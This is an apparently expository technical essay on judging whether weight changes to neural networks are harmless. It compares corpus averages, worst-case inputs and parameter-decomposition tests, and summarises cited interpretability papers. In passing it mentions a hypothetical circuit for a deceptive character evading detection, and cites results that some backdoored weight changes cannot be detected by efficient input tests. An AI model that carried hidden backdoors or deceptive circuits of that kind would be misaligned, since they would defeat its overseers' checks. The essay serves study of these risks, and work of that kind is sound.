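People use models on inputs that differ from the training data, and they want to know whether a weight change is safe on those inputs. Evaluating the model only on the training data may not detect harm, as with the memorized answers in the modular addition network.

A broad corpus that includes the training data is also the safer choice if the test is exact. As proved above, any change that preserves the outputs on the whole corpus also preserves them on the training data, but the reverse can fail. This advantage shrinks if the test applies a cut-off to the average, because the extra text reduces the weight of the training data. One remedy is to average over each source separately and require each average to meet the cut-off.

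Even an average over a broad corpus may poorly predict the effects on a particular use. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) treats the relation between divergence and the rate of flips, or changed answers, as dependent on the corpus, so the same KL divergence can correspond to different numbers of flips on different kinds of text. The paper also cites a finding by Nikolić and colleagues that KL divergence tracks how much two models disagree but not in which direction, so averaging it over a broad corpus doesn't by itself show whether the changed answers are better or worse.

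### Measuring flatness on a named subset

A researcher with a specific question can average over the relevant texts alone. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, George Wang and colleagues define a version of the learning coefficient for this purpose. They choose a data distribution q′, which need not be the training distribution, and a set V of weights, such as those of one attention head. Holding all other weights fixed, they let vol(t) be the volume of nearby settings of V that change the loss on q′ by less than t. The coefficient is

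λ(V, q′) = −lim log₂ [ vol(t/2) / vol(t) ]

as t goes to zero, which is the ordinary learning coefficient restricted to V and measured on q′. To estimate it, they run the usual sampler on text from q′ and let only the weights in V move. They call the coefficient data-refined when q′ differs from the training distribution, and weight-refined when V is only part of the network.

Wang and colleagues studied an attention-only transformer with two layers of eight heads each. Two heads in the second layer were induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. If "A B" has occurred and "A" appears again, an induction head helps to predict "B". Most of the other heads in that layer had memorized common sequences of tokens. Code often repeats names and syntax, so they predicted that on code the coefficient would rise for induction heads and fall for heads specialized in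 sequences that are uncommon in code. The estimates agreed with both predictions.

The two induction heads had nearly identical coefficients on the training distribution, but one head's coefficient was clearly higher on code. Wang and colleagues then replaced each head's output with its average and looked at which predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher coefficient on code, these predictions involved more punctuation and special characters. This independent test confirmed a difference between the heads that averaging over the training distribution had hidden.

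Wang and colleagues' estimates are higher on code than on the whole corpus, which appears to conflict with the proof about adding data. They treat code as part of the training distribution, and a behavioural coefficient in the limit of small t can't be higher on a part than on the whole. But their estimates come from the training loss and don't have to follow this ordering, and their sampler has a non-zero cut-off. Suppose a weight has a curvature of 1 on code and zero elsewhere, and code is 1% of the text. With an inverse temperature of 30, which they used for these datasets, and a penalty of 1, the sampler would give the weight a coefficient of about 0.48 on code and 0.12 on the whole corpus. The higher value on code probably reflects how often the mechanism is needed as well as how much freedom the weights have.

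They also estimated the coefficient of the entire network on other data, including children's stories, scientific abstracts and several human languages. Most of the training curves looked like the original one shifted up or down, but those for programming languages did not. So for this small model, changing the corpus often changed the size of the estimate without changing which stages of training it revealed.

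The definition requires the trained weights to be a minimum of the loss on q′. But training seeks a minimum on the training distribution, and the same weights need not be a minimum on code alone. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator assumes a minimum and that they can't verify one, and they trust the ordering of their estimates more than the values. Using the behavioural loss on q′ instead would remove this problem.

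### How flatness responds to a shift in the data

Later work from the same school asks what happens when the distribution shifts slightly. Sample weights near the trained ones, as for the learning coefficient, and average some quantity φ over the samples, such as the loss on a chosen dataset. The susceptibility is the rate at which this average changes, divided by the inverse temperature, as the data shift from the training distribution towards another one. Up to a small correction it equals

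−Cov( φ(w), L′(w) − L(w) ),

where L and L′ are the losses on the two distributions and the covariance is over the sampled weights w. If the difference between the losses doesn't vary together with φ, the shift has no effect on φ to first order.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) points out that the susceptibility for a new distribution is the average of the susceptibilities of its individual tokens, so one can measure the tokens once and predict the response to any mixture of them. The values for single tokens average to zero over the training distribution, so unless all are zero, some are positive and some are negative. Shifts towards individual tokens can therefore each produce a response while a shift towards a mixture of them produces none. This cancellation comes from the loss. *Patterning* uses the relation in reverse, to find changes in the data that would produce a desired change in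 the network.

Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) show in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* how much the choice of tokens can matter. They trained a transformer with 15 million weights to predict 16 × 16 grids, site by site from the bottom row up. Each site was occupied or empty, and every grid contained a connected path of occupied sites from bottom to top. A parameter h, between 0.35 and 0.6, controlled the density of occupied sites.

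At most sites, the path does not constrain the answer, and these sites dominated the loss throughout training. The susceptibility computed from all sites was negative for sparse grids and positive for dense ones, and it faded as the transformer became calibrated across the range. It gave little information about whether the model had learned to build a path. Hitchcock and colleagues then counted only the loss at critical sites, those that must be occupied for a path to exist given the sites already seen. This susceptibility was positive at every density and largest for sparse grids, which they took to mean that sparse grids make the path easier to learn. They retrained the model on different mixtures, and it learned faster when sparse grids were more common.

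In their 2026 paper on language model parameters, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest a similar practical rule for decomposing weights. They would ask which pieces someone might realistically remove, and on which subsets of the data they would study the result. They also propose decomposing a model on a single subset. This would miss the pieces needed only for other data, but it might take much less compute.

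### Which data count for a fine-tuned model?

Most language models in use go through at least two stages of training. In pretraining they learn to predict the text in a huge corpus, and in fine-tuning they learn to answer questions, follow instructions or carry out tasks. Both stages shape the final weights, so "the training set" is ambiguous.

Suppose a circuit helps a model write the lines of a deceptive character who is trying not to get caught. It matters on only one token in 10,000 of the pretraining corpus, where it lowers the loss by 2 nats. Its average contribution over the corpus is then 0.0002 nats, so it would count as degenerate under a cut-off of 0.001 nats. If fine-tuning led the model to use the same circuit on one token in 20 of its own answers, with the same effect on each, its average contribution there would be 0.1 nats, which is 500 times as large and well above the cut-off.

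Pooling the two stages in proportion to their size doesn't help. If fine-tuning supplied 0.1% of the tokens, the pooled average would be 0.0003 nats, and the circuit would still pass. Using only the fine-tuning data has the opposite fault, because a fine-tuned model still relies on languages and facts it learned in pretraining, which may not appear in the fine-tuning data.

Which data to average over depends on the question. Finding out what a deployed model's weights do requires text like the text it produces in use. To study what fine-tuning changed, one can compare the weights before and after and test the difference on the fine-tuning data. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest applying their decomposition to such a difference. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) studies reward models, which score other models' answers, and measures susceptibilities to shifts in the preference data. Each item is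 a prompt with a preferred answer and a rejected one, so the inputs and the loss both differ from those of pretraining.

That difference makes a loss-based definition hard to apply. A fine-tuned model is usually not at a minimum of the pretraining loss, and training by reward may have no set of correct next tokens. The KL divergence requires neither a minimum nor correct tokens, so one can compute it separately on pretraining text, fine-tuning text and the model's own answers.

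### Does weight decay make the choice unimportant?

One reply is that the choice of data hardly matters, because weight decay removes the weights that training doesn't use. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, and gradients restore only the weights that help lower the loss. Unused weights should therefore be close to zero by the end of training and have little effect on the network's output for any input.

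How close an unused weight gets to zero depends on the length of training. Suppose the learning rate is 0.0003 and the weight decay coefficient is 0.1, so each step shrinks the weight by 0.003%. After 100,000 steps, about 5% of its original size remains. If the learning rate falls during the run and averages half its initial value, 22% remains. After only 20,000 steps at the full rate, 55% remains.

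The effect on the output can be smaller still. The earlier neuron, ReLU(x − 5), is off for all training inputs from 0 to 3. If its incoming weight, bias and outgoing weight all shrink to 5% of their original values, its output at x = 6 falls from 1 to 0.0025, because the incoming and outgoing factors multiply. If they shrink only to 55%, it falls to 0.30. The reply is therefore a good one for neurons that never switch on during training, if training is long enough.

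It doesn't apply to weights that training uses. Take the earlier pair of neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 0.5), which the single neuron ReLU(2x − 0.5) could replace without changing any training output. If we split the single neuron's factor of 2 evenly between its incoming and outgoing weights, making each √2, the squared weights add up to 4 in both versions. Weight decay that excludes biases then penalizes both versions equally, even though they give different outputs on some new inputs.

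A more basic objection is that removing an unused weight doesn't make changes to it harmless. Suppose all training inputs have x₁ = x₂ and the network computes 6x₁ − 4x₂. Weight decay will gradually turn this into x₁ + x₂, the version with the smallest weights that gives the same training outputs. On the new input (1, 0), the output falls from 6 to 1. Deleting the unused part of the weights now has no effect, because none is left. But the training loss is still flat along the direction between the two sets of weights, and an edit that moves the weights back along it raises the output on (1, 0) from 1 to 6 again. Weight decay therefore protects against surprises when a researcher removes part of the weights, but not when a researcher adds to them.

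In practice, training with weight decay can leave unneeded parts in a network. Nanda and colleagues trained their modular addition network this way, and removing parts of it still lowered the loss. Bushnaq and colleagues (2024) suggest that those parts may have remained because the network had not fully converged. No published study seems to have measured how much weight decay reduces the effects of flat directions on unfamiliar text in a large language model.

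### One edit, judged on two sets of text

In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues edited their small language model and measured the side effects on two sets of tokens. They wanted the model to complete every emoticon with an "o", making a surprised face such as ":o", without changing its other predictions. Their decomposition included a piece active mainly on the first character of emoticons. Each piece reads from one direction in the activations and writes to another. Bushnaq and colleagues changed this piece's write direction so that it strongly raised the score of "o".

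For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters (small additions to a weight matrix) for the same matrix. Each training example contained a token on which the emoticon piece mattered and the 20 tokens on either side. Training rewarded predicting "o" after that token and penalized KL divergence from the original model on the other tokens. They trained some adapters on 10 examples and others on 947.

One measure of side effects was the KL divergence on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon, in 50 examples held out from training. The other was the KL divergence over the whole dataset, on all tokens where the piece didn't matter. The table shows which method had the better trade-off between predicting "o" and avoiding side effects.

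| Adapter's training examples | Surrounding tokens | Whole dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Adapter | Hand edit |
| 947 | Adapter | Adapter |

The adapters trained on 10 examples did better than the hand edit on the surrounding tokens but worse on the broader test.

The proof about adding data suggests why. Ten examples contain at most 410 token positions, so the activations that the matrix reads can span at most 410 of their 3,072 dimensions. Changing the matrix along at least 87% of its possible directions therefore has no effect on its output anywhere in the adapter's training text. A standard LoRA adapter starts with random read directions, and the training examples provide no gradient to remove the parts outside those 410 dimensions, which other texts can activate. The 947 examples provide up to 38,827 positions, more than enough to span all 3,072 dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't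 test this explanation, but it fits their results.

The comparison is weak evidence about hand editing in general. Bushnaq and colleagues call it very preliminary and say that they chose the example because the model had a few pieces devoted to emoticons. They also used the first editing technique they tried. The hand edit didn't really use less data than the adapters, since it relied on a decomposition fitted to a large corpus. They used the same decomposition to select the adapters' training examples.

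The measure over the whole dataset is itself an average, so it too could hide a large change on a rare token.

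## Taking the worst input instead of the average

The average change in output can be small even when the change on a rare token is large, so this definition uses the largest change instead. Let P and Q be the original and changed networks' predictions on an input. A weight change is worst-case output-flat over a chosen set of inputs, the permitted set, if the largest value of D(P‖Q) over that set is below the cut-off. For a language model, each input is the text up to some position.

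### How the maximum differs from the average

For n equally weighted inputs, the largest divergence is at least the average and at most n times the average. One is therefore zero exactly when the other is, so the two definitions agree if no change is allowed. They also give the same learning coefficient. The region where the maximum is below ε contains the region where the average is below ε/n and lies inside the region where the average is below ε. As ε goes to zero, the volumes of the inner and outer regions shrink with the same exponent, so the volume of the region where the maximum is below ε does too.

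The definitions differ greatly at a practical cut-off because n is large. For the earlier mechanism, which is used on one token in a million, the average is 0.000005 nats and the maximum is 5 nats.

Taking the maximum also avoids the earlier problem where adding computer code to a corpus of prose made a direction output-flat. With the maximum, adding inputs can only remove weight changes from the flat set, whatever the cut-off.

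Unlike the average, the maximum over inputs can't be described by a single matrix. Suppose one input is sensitive only to the first of two weights and another only to the second, with a curvature of 1 in each case. The small weight changes whose average effect stays below a threshold form a disc, while those whose maximum effect stays below it form a square. No matrix describes the square, so methods such as K-FAC have no eigenvectors with which to rank directions by their worst-case effect.

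### A layer with four weights

Take a layer that reads two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and computes scores for two tokens. It has two rows of two weights. Adding the same numbers to both rows never changes the probabilities, which accounts for two of the four dimensions. The other two are changes c₁ and c₂ in the difference between the rows. They shift the difference between the scores by

s = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂.

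Suppose the original layer gives both tokens the same score on every input. The KL divergence is then ln cosh(s/2), where cosh u = (eᵘ + e⁻ᵘ)/2. It stays within a cut-off of 0.01 nats when s is between −0.283 and 0.283. The table shows how far each weight difference can change on its own.

| Permitted size of x₁ | Permitted size of x₂ | Largest c₁ that passes | Largest c₂ that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
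| up to 1 | 0 | 0.28 | no limit |
| up to 1 | up to 0.1 | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| up to 1 | up to 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| up to 1 | up to 10 | 0.28 | 0.028 |
| up to 100 | up to 100 | 0.0028 | 0.0028 |

If x₂ is zero throughout the training data, as in the top row, c₂ can take any value. As the set of permitted inputs grows, the flat set shrinks toward c₁ = c₂ = 0, leaving only the exact symmetries.

With a positive cut-off, weight changes very close to the exact symmetries of a real language model still pass, even when every possible text is permitted. This is because the model accepts only a finite list of tokens and its normalization keeps the activations from growing without limit.

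### The case for the worst input

The argument begins with the claim that trained weights contain connections that matter only on inputs no corpus contains. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, provide some evidence for it. They multiplied out the matrices of a one-layer transformer to find the strength of each connection between its tokens, internal features and outputs. They then estimated how much removing each connection would change the predictions, as an average KL divergence over about 537 million tokens. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to the output raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Its average effect is about a thousand times smaller than that of the token's most effective connections, because other parts of the network outvote it. They also recall that in Claude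 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, many connections join features that were never active together in millions of tokens. (These connections are products of weight matrices, so removing one doesn't correspond to any single change in the weights.)

The next premise is that some possible input would make such a connection affect the network's output. This doesn't follow from the connection's strength. Perhaps no text activates both features at once, or other parts of the network always outweigh the connection's effect on "utions".

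If such an input exists but isn't in the corpus, an average over the corpus gives it no weight. When Turner and colleagues removed the 70% of connections with the smallest average effect, the average loss rose by about 0.01 nats. It would also rise by that much if the loss rose by 10 nats on one token in 1,000 and didn't change on the rest.

Finally, the worst input has to matter in practice. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a case where it would. Suppose researchers edit a reward model to bring its scores closer to human values, then train another network to score highly on it. Because that training searches for high scores, it may find the inputs on which the edit fails, however rare they were in the test data.

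The premises are plausible, but they support a second change to the test besides taking the maximum, which is to permit a set of inputs larger than any collection of text. The maximum over a corpus misses inputs outside the corpus, just as the average does, so a researcher has to search the larger set to find them.

### Strings that nobody would write

The small language model accepts 512 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,277, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁷ different full-length inputs. Judging from its loss of 2.71 nats per token, at most about e^(2.71 × 512), or 10⁶⁰³, of them resemble ordinary text. Nearly all the rest are meaningless, and nothing steers an unrestricted search for the worst input toward the meaningful ones.

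The network's predictions on meaningless strings are by-products of training, like an English-only model's predictions on Korean. A small weight change may therefore alter them a great deal without affecting anything the network learned to do. A researcher who counts every such change as important could find few flat directions besides the exact symmetries, which is the problem that led people to look for data-dependent degeneracy. Meaningless strings do matter if someone might enter them on purpose, but that is more a question about security than about what the network has learned.

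### Interference between stored features

A network can store more features than its activation space has dimensions, which is called superposition. A feature here is a direction that represents some property of the input. Superposition works because few features are active at a time, but the directions can't all be at right angles, so each active feature also produces a small signal along the directions of others. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, explain how an attacker can use this overlap. Each of these signals is negligible by itself, but an input that activates many overlapping features in the right proportions can make them add up.

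Suppose a piece of the weights reads one feature in a 768-dimensional space and adds the result to a token's score. Two random directions in this space typically overlap by about 0.036. If the feature that the piece reads is absent but 100 others are active with strength 0.1, each adds or subtracts about 0.0036. The total is about 0.036 on a typical input, where the signs are mixed, and 0.36 on an input chosen to make all the signs agree. If the token competes with one other, equally likely token, removing the piece causes a KL divergence of 0.00016 nats on the typical input and 0.016 on the chosen one.

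There is good evidence that superposition makes toy models more vulnerable to adversarial inputs. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that this vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, though the paper is cautious about extending the result to real networks. Gorton and Lewis trained networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and attacked them with changes a tenth the size of an average input. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and training them to resist attacks reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could measure superposition only indirectly, but the results were consistent with those from the toy models. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that superposition is sufficient for this vulnerability but not necessary, so a network without any interference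 could still perform badly on its worst inputs.

It is less clear how far this applies to language models. An attacker can slightly adjust every pixel of an image but can change text only in whole tokens, which makes it harder to set the strengths of 100 features at will.

Whether interference should count depends partly on what the definition is for. In the informal note *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call the connections that interference produces real but "essentially noise", since they don't help the network and may raise its loss. They would like to separate these connections from the rest and consider them only when relevant. They think it quite likely that alignment work can ignore these connections, but say this claim needs serious scrutiny. An unrestricted worst-case definition counts all interference that an input can amplify, whatever the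 purpose.

### When a search finds nothing

A search for the worst input gives a lower bound on the maximum divergence. If it finds an input with a divergence of 3 nats, the maximum is at least 3 nats, but if it finds nothing above 0.001 nats, the maximum could still be much larger.

Random sampling needs about three million inputs for a 95% chance of including a one-in-a-million case. Following the gradient of the divergence is usually faster, but it can fail where the gradient is zero. The earlier functions ReLU(x − 5) and ReLU(2x − 8) are both zero near x = 3, so a gradient search that starts there stops immediately and finds no difference, although at x = 6 the outputs are 1 and 4.

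The estimated maximum also depends on how long the search runs. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the worst combination of weights to remove, rather than the worst input, the KL divergence rose from 0.83 nats after 20 search steps to 40.2 after 320. Stopping at 20 steps would have greatly underestimated the maximum. More computation can't always solve the problem, since *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test on inputs can detect certain weight changes.

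For small networks, researchers can prove a bound on the worst-case difference in outputs instead of searching for the worst input. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for circuits in image classifiers, meaning small sets of neurons or filters that reproduce the classifier's scores when everything else outputs zero. Setting a neuron's output to zero has the same effect as deleting its outgoing weights, so this tests a change in weights. They joined the full network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A verification program then bounded the difference between their scores at every point in a region around given images.

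They compared these circuits with others that they had found by the same procedure but checked only on sampled inputs.

| Images | Sampled check: share that held over the whole region | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved | Seconds, sampled | Seconds, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 | 2,971 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.11 | 991 |
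| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 | 612 |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 | 180 |

On every dataset, most circuits that passed the sampled check failed somewhere in the region. Circuits that held throughout the region needed only a few more neurons or filters, but meeting this worst-case requirement took much more time. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification remains limited for state-of-the-art models. A proof also covers only its own region. For images, a small region around a real example contains nearly identical images, but text has no obvious equivalent.

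### Between the average and the worst case

One compromise is to search only plausible text, such as text on which a second language model's average loss is below 5 nats per token. This excludes most meaningless strings, but it can admit a meaningless phrase repeated many times, because language models predict repetition well. It may also exclude a correct sentence in a rare language. Even with this restriction, the search is not guaranteed to find the maximum.

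Another option is to sample inputs from a fixed distribution and report a high quantile of the divergence, such as the 99th percentile, which only 1% of inputs exceed. Unlike the maximum, this quantile can be bounded with known confidence from a modest sample. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,049 independent samples are enough to bound the 99th percentile with 95% confidence, using the sixth-largest divergence in the sample as the bound.

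They applied the idea to three circuits that earlier researchers had found in small language models. One circuit completes a sentence with the right person's name, one predicts the next parameter in a description of a Python function, and one picks a year later than a given year. They replaced the contributions from outside each circuit with those from another input, changing activations instead of weights, and measured the KL divergence on a million pairs of inputs.

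| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | 99.99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 4.91 | 5.31 |
| Python parameter | 3.91 | 8.03 | 10.58 | 12.07 |
| Person's name | 5.15 | 9.25 | 12.25 | 14.64 |

All four measures rank the circuits in the same order, and the means alone are large enough to show that the circuits were poor substitutes for the full models. The worst inputs were more useful for finding out why. For the name circuit, they often involved a romantic object, a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that some part of the model outside the circuit responds to romance. In seven of the ten worst cases for the Python circuit, the replacement contributions came from the same input, which had a parameter called "file".

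Unlike a quantile, the mean of the worst 1% of divergences depends on how large all of those divergences are. It is at least as large as the 99th percentile and at most 100 times the overall average, so it still dilutes rare changes, though a hundred times less than the average does.

The last option, already suggested for a broad corpus, is to average over each named kind of text separately and apply the cut-off to the largest average. Someone has to think of the right kinds, but the worst inputs in a sample can suggest them. The name circuit's test used only eight objects, so averaging over each object separately would probably have revealed the problem with romantic ones.

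To compare the measures, take five invented directions and a step of fixed length along each:

- General changes every prediction by 0.003 nats, on any input.
- Commas changes 2% of predictions by 0.1 nats, evenly across all subjects.
- Chess changes one prediction in 10,000 by 5 nats. All of these are in writing about chess, which makes up 1% of the corpus.
- Knitting changes some predictions in knitting patterns by 3 nats, and the corpus contains no knitting patterns.
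- Interference changes predictions in the corpus by 0.0001 nats. The change reaches 0.001 on the worst plausible text and 8 on one meaningless string.

| Direction | Average | 99th percentile | Mean of worst 1% | Average on chess | Worst plausible text | Worst string |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Commas | 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
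| Chess | 0.0005 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5 | 5 |
| Knitting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Interference | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 8 |

Of the five directions, the general one matters most when ranked by the average and least when ranked by the worst string. With a cut-off of 0.01 nats, all five pass on the average, but only the general one passes on the worst string. Using the same cut-off for both tests is rather strict for the comma direction, since 0.1 nats on a single prediction is a much smaller change than 0.1 nats on every prediction. A test based on the maximum should normally have a looser cut-off than one based on the average.

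The 99th percentile doesn't detect the chess direction, because 99.99% of predictions don't change. The mean of the worst 1% does, but if the direction affected only one prediction in a million, that mean would be 0.0005, too small to detect. Averaging over only the worst 0.01% would bring it back to 0.05, but a reliable estimate would require more text.

Every measure calculated from the corpus is zero for the knitting direction. To find it, a researcher must either search plausible text successfully or think of adding knitting patterns to the corpus. The search is worth trying when the changed network will receive text from many sources, but a low result is much weaker evidence than a high one.

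## Matching outputs or keeping the task loss when weights are split into components

A change of weights can be harmless on one input and ruinous on the next. Parameter decomposition makes use of this. It writes a network's weights as a sum of components,

θ* = θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_C,

chosen so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. Countless sets of components have the right total, so a great deal depends on what "needs" means. Largely the same researchers have proposed three methods since January 2025. All three compare outputs with those of the original network, not with correct answers, but they remove different things before making the comparison.

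### Three tests for an unneeded component

In attribution-based parameter decomposition, Braun and colleagues use gradients to estimate each component's effect on the output. For each input, the method keeps roughly the k components with the largest estimated effects and removes the rest. It then trains the components so that the ones it kept reproduce the original network's output. A different computation can produce the same output, so in some experiments they also require some of the activations inside the network to match those of the original.

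But a gradient describes small changes, and removing a component is a large one. Suppose two components each add 1 to a number s, and the output equals s but is capped at 1. With both components present, s is 2 and the gradient is zero, so both seem irrelevant, yet removing both takes the output from 1 to 0. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (June 2025) makes this general criticism of attributions. It also says that the earlier method found the known mechanisms of toy networks only for a very narrow range of settings, partly because the user must choose k in advance.

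The stochastic method actually removes pieces of the network instead of relying on the estimate. It splits every weight matrix into rank-one pieces, and small auxiliary networks predict a causal importance g between 0 and 1 for each piece on each input. The method then multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1, called a mask. A piece with importance 1 therefore stays at full strength, while a piece with importance 0 can be scaled by anything from 0 to 1. The method recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy networks from the earlier paper and in two harder ones.

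For their language model, Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) kept this rule but added an adversary, an optimizer that looks for the permitted masks that change the output most. Training uses both random and adversarial masks.

### The masked-reconstruction loss

The rule for the mask on a piece is

m = g + (1 − g)r, with r between 0 and 1.

Multiplying each piece by its mask and adding the results gives a new set of weight matrices. If P is the original network's prediction and Q_m the prediction with these matrices, the masked-reconstruction loss is the average of

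D(P‖Q_m)

over the data. In the stochastic version r is random, and in the adversarial version gradient ascent chooses r to make the loss as large as possible. Setting every g to 1 would make this loss almost zero without explaining anything, so training also charges for importance, by adding up g^p over all pieces for some positive power p. Whatever part of a matrix the pieces fail to cover counts as unneeded on every input, and the masks can remove that too.

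The loss is a behavioural loss, except that the change of weights varies with the position in the text. Calling a set of pieces unneeded at some position means that the output stays the same throughout a box of weight settings, with the original network at one corner and the network without any of those pieces at the opposite corner. This is a much stronger claim than zero curvature at θ*, which concerns only weights very close to the original network. In the 67-million-weight model, about 10,000 pieces are in use and an average position needs 205 of them, so the box has nearly 9,800 dimensions from the unneeded ones among these pieces alone.

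### A component that makes the answer worse

Suppose a network chooses between two answers. On one input, component A adds 2 to the correct answer's score and component B subtracts 1 from it. The wrong answer has a score of 0.

| Components left in | Probability of the correct answer | Task loss | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0 |
| A | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.083 |
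| B | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.462 |
| Neither | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.111 |

A method for keeping the task loss low drops component B, even without a penalty on components, because removing B lowers the loss from 0.313 to 0.127. Output matching keeps B unless the cut-off is above 0.083 nats.

Pruning, which removes weights to make a network smaller, normally aims to preserve the loss or the accuracy, which justifies removing B. Much circuit discovery similarly looks for the smallest part of a network that still gives the right answer, although some of it scores circuits by KL divergence from the full model. Removing B is harder to defend in circuit discovery. This network assigns 27% probability to the wrong answer, but only 12% without B, so component A alone can't explain the original figure.

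Output matching can also use a target other than the original output. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, decompose gradients instead of weights. The loss in the title is the divergence between the network's output on one input and its output on another, randomly chosen input, not the task loss. For models that output probabilities, they measure it by KL divergence.

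The target must differ from the network's own output because the network's divergence from its own output has zero gradient at θ*, which leaves nothing to decompose. The correct answer would be a poor target. If the network already gives it a probability of 0.999, the loss changes at a rate of only 0.001 as the answer's score changes, so the weights that produced it would have very small gradients. Chrisman and colleagues also considered a uniform output and the average output as targets, but thought another input's output was the least biased of the three.

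They then look for a set of directions in weight space from which a few are enough to reconstruct any one of these gradients. In a toy network that represents five features in two dimensions, they found one direction per feature. The reconstruction error was 19%, which they explained by interference between features. Moving the weights along one direction mainly changed the outputs on inputs containing its feature. However, the method shares a weakness with attributions. In the example where the output stops rising at 1, the gradient is zero whatever the target.

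### Pruning for a single prediction

In the 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues also used the task loss for a narrow question, which was to find the pieces of the small language model that produce one particular prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They fitted new importances for this prompt alone, using the cross-entropy loss on "her" instead of the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary. They did this with and without random and adversarial masks. The table gives the resulting probability of "her" under three tests.

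| Masks used while pruning | Pieces kept | Each piece scaled by its importance | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The importances themselves | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six pieces form two clear pathways. One carries the femaleness of "princess" forward to the next word, and the other responds to the verb. Together they give "her" a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 in the full model. This improves the task loss, lowering the cross-entropy from 0.53 to 0.11. But it also means a KL divergence of at least 0.32 nats between the two output distributions, however the remaining probability is spread, so the six pieces are a poor account of what the model computes.

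The six pieces are also fragile, because the probability of "her" falls below 0.0005 when the adversary restores some of the supposedly unneeded pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six pieces do nothing to suppress computations that favour other words. The same problem arises in the toy network if we add a component C, which raises the correct score by 1 and so offsets B. Pruning on the task loss alone can then discard B and C together, but pruning with an adversary has to keep C, because the adversary can restore B without C.

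B still doesn't have to stay, because putting it back alongside C only restores the original loss. So even with adversarial masks, keeping the task loss doesn't require matching the original outputs. For example, the 150 pieces on their own give "her" a probability of 1.000. Even this set isn't fully robust, because the adversary lowered that probability to 0.443 in only four search steps.

A second prompt shows that the easier test can be badly misleading. After "< u , v", the model predicts a closing bracket with probability 0.547. Removing the pruned set's layer 1 attention-output pieces at the last position from the full model cuts this to 0.015, so these pieces matter. But when only the pruned set is run, scaled by importance, the probability stays at about 1.000 after the same pieces are removed. Under adversarial masks, removing them lowers it to 0.021.

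Using cross-entropy here is consistent with using KL divergence for the decomposition, but it serves a different purpose. It identifies what the model needs to assign "her" at least as high a probability as before. Identifying what produces the probability of 0.586 and the probabilities of the alternatives requires the KL divergence at that position, which the paper describes as another option.

### Why a low average error is not enough

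Output matching can also fail. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a worthless decomposition that reproduces every training output perfectly. For each training input x, it has a component θ_x that is constructed to give the original output on x and is labeled as needed only on x. One more component, labeled as unneeded on every input, makes the total equal θ*. The θ_x components form a lookup table of the training data and can be built without looking at the original weights.

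A network with a single weight, which outputs 3x, illustrates the problem. For the inputs 1 and 2, the lookup-table description has a component of 3 for each input and a leftover component of −3. On the input 1, keeping only the matching component gives the right output, 3. The description that reflects the network's actual computation has one component of 3, needed on both inputs. Both descriptions have zero error and use one component per input, so these two measures don't distinguish them.

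The mask rule can reject the lookup table. If the other two components are unneeded on the input 1, removing the −3 and leaving the second 3 in place should not change the output. But doing so makes both the weight and the output 6 instead of 3. With 1,000 inputs, the leftover component would be −2,997, and removing it alone would give a weight of 3,000.

The mask rule also counts components that cancel each other as needed. Suppose the first toy network, with A and B, had two more components that add 3 and −3 to the correct answer's score. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all the unneeded components at once would accept the pair as unneeded. But removing only the +3 lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.731 to 0.119, a divergence of 1.01 nats, and removing only the −3 raises it to 0.982, a divergence of 0.51 nats.

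Bushnaq and colleagues require this, even though the network works without either component, because they want explanations of single inputs to combine. Suppose the +3 component is useful by itself on another input. A combined explanation would keep every component that either explanation needs, which includes the +3 but not the −3, and the prediction on the first input would be wrong. Merging explanations is safe if every permitted combination works.

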